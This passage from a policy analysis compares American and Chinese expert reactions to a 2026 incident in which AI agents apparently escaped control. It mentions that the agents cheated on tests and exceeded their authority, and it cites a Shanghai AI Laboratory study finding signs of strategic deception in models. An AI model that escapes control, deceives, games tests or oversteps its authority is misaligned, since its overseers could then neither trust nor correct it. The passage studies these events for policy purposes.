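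| ITIF (Castro) | Risks are real, but the worst are speculative | Excessive pessimism | Targeted safeguards, no ban |

### Differences between and within the two countries

The Americans disagreed with each other more than the Chinese did about how dangerous the incident was. CNAS (2026) saw a growing gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it. A METR investigator, writing personally on the blog Planned Obsolescence, feared that this warning "might be the last one we get". The Foundation for American Innovation treated the attack as a normal accident that people should expect and even welcome, because it leaves them better prepared. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, Klonick (2026) blamed self-serving hype for pushing regulators towards the wrong fixes.

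The Chinese experts' views varied less. All of them took the incident seriously, and none proposed slowing AI down. Zheng Youde, a law professor in Wuhan, came closest to Klonick's suspicion. He found it odd that American companies warned about AI and then raced ahead with it.

Zheng's views also show how poorly nationality predicts opinions on policy. In an article on 20 September, Zheng reviewed the arguments from Carnegie, the Center for American Progress and ITIF and borrowed from all three. Zheng adopted Castro's point that lost benefits need to be counted, Sheehan's idea of mutual learning, and the Center for American Progress's idea of a hotline. Castro is closer to Xiao than to many people in Washington on the balance between safety and growth.

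The practical remedies overlap even more. Sun, Hu and IAPS all want incident reporting. Zeng, Sun and METR want independent outsiders to check companies. IAPS and China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 both call for identifiers for agents, and Zeng praised the framework for this. Safety engineers ordinarily respond to accidents in these ways, so the remedies probably don't depend much on ideology.

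American and Chinese institutes differed most clearly in whom they were willing to criticise. American institutes criticised an American company, American law and the president's policy. A later Carnegie commentary by Jeffrey Prescott accused Washington, Beijing and the AI industry of choosing "ceremony over action" at the September summit. The harshest Chinese criticism was of the United States. The sharpest Chinese remarks about China were Xiao's complaint about the agenda and Hu's about testing methods.

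This comparison is a little unfair to the Chinese institutes, because the agents were American and it was reasonable to look for faults on the American side. An escape from a Chinese laboratory would be a much better test. State media also chose which experts and remarks to use, so a Chinese scholar who thought the incident was overblown may not have appeared on television.

### The Chinese model that helped Hugging Face

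When Hugging Face first asked a commercial AI model for help, the model's safety restrictions got in the way. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, on its own computers. Commentators drew different lessons from this. Guangming Daily and Xiao saw a case for international cooperation. Sherman (2026) found in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that the American and Chinese AI industries depend on each other. CEPA, a Washington institute on European policy, used the incident to argue against hasty safety laws and against shutting out Chinese models. IAPS called for giving trusted defenders better access to American models.

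The cooperation argument is the weakest of these. Hugging Face could download the model and run it without anyone in China agreeing to help, so the episode shows the value of open models but is little evidence of whether the two governments could work together in an emergency. CEPA is right that restrictions can hurt defenders, but a law on testing or reporting wouldn't necessarily do so.

### What Xi meant by loss of control

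Xi Jinping spoke about preventing loss of control in his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, a day after Hugging Face's announcement and four days before OpenAI's. The incident almost certainly did not prompt the speech, because a leader's speech takes longer than a day to prepare and OpenAI had not yet identified its agents. But every Chinese reaction described above came after both the speech and the incident, so the authors may have been following Xi, responding to the incident, or both.

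Specialists disagreed about the speech itself. In DigiChina's forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS called it Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI. Xi had raised the same danger at a Politburo study session in January, but he was talking about future technologies in general. Arcesati cautioned that Xi may not have meant what Western safety researchers mean by the term. Chinese officials also use "control" for political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, and an essay published the day before in the party's main theory journal was about preserving human judgment and power. But Xi also distinguished risks inherent in AI from those that come from its use, which might mean that he worries about flaws in the models themselves.

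Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, saw a real change in emphasis. Chinese leaders used to mention safety only at the end of their remarks, and Lu thought the dangers of advanced models had seemed distant to them while Chinese models lagged. Now that those models are approaching the frontier, China needs to address foreign concerns if it wants to lead. Lu left open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected practical results, including more testing before release and stricter limits on what Chinese companies can publish.

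The Center for American Progress offered a more cynical explanation. An AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the party's hold on power, and Beijing probably thinks such an AI is more likely to come from a rushed American laboratory than from a Chinese one. That would give Xi a selfish reason to worry about losing control of AI, and self-interest may be a more reliable motive than generosity. This explanation also fits Zhong's commentary well, though nobody outside the leadership can confirm it.

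These readings are partly compatible, because a leader can fear unpredictable machines and also want political control and foreign respect. Schaefer's reading has the advantage that outsiders can check it. In late October Hu was still asking for stronger independent testing before release, which suggests that China did not yet have enough of it. Another small clue comes from Graylin and colleagues, who report that several of Graylin's Chinese contacts at the Shanghai conference supported, without prompting from him, an international standard for AI safety tests modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. The conference ended on 20 July, before OpenAI's admission, so they were not reacting to it.

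### Following the leader or the incident

The wording of the later texts gives some indication of how closely each followed Xi's speech. Zhong quoted all four of the speech's main points and took the call for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response directly from it. Guangming Daily's reporter ended with a close paraphrase of Xi's line about promptly improving measures against loss of control. Xiao quoted Xi at length to show Americans that Beijing was serious. Hu's article did not mention Xi.

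But Xi's speech does not explain the details, because he had not discussed agents that cheat on tests, and Hu's three causes concern specific faults in how companies train, isolate and monitor models. The speech probably made loss of control a safer and more attractive subject for state media, and the incident gave the experts something specific to say about it.

Not all Chinese writers followed Xi in discussing loss of control. Minister Chen Yixin left it out of his September list of AI risks, although Xi's speech and the incident had both come earlier. If a minister could leave it out, the scholars who discussed it were probably not just obeying a signal from Xi.

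Chinese experts had also raised the danger before July 2026. The first AI Safety Governance Framework warned of it in 2024, Zhou Hui proposed an emergency brake in late 2025, and CICIR's researchers wrote about the danger in 2025 and May 2026. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory tested 18 models and found signs that several might deceive people strategically. Even the safeguards that Zhong took from Xi largely repeated the readout of the April 2025 Politburo session.

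CAICT's position changed more than that of the scholars who were already worried. Less than a year after CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-low priority, Hu was asking for early action, before the problem spread, on models that exceed their authority. CAICT's tests are the best evidence that this was more than a response to Xi, and publishing them with the models' names would make that case much stronger.
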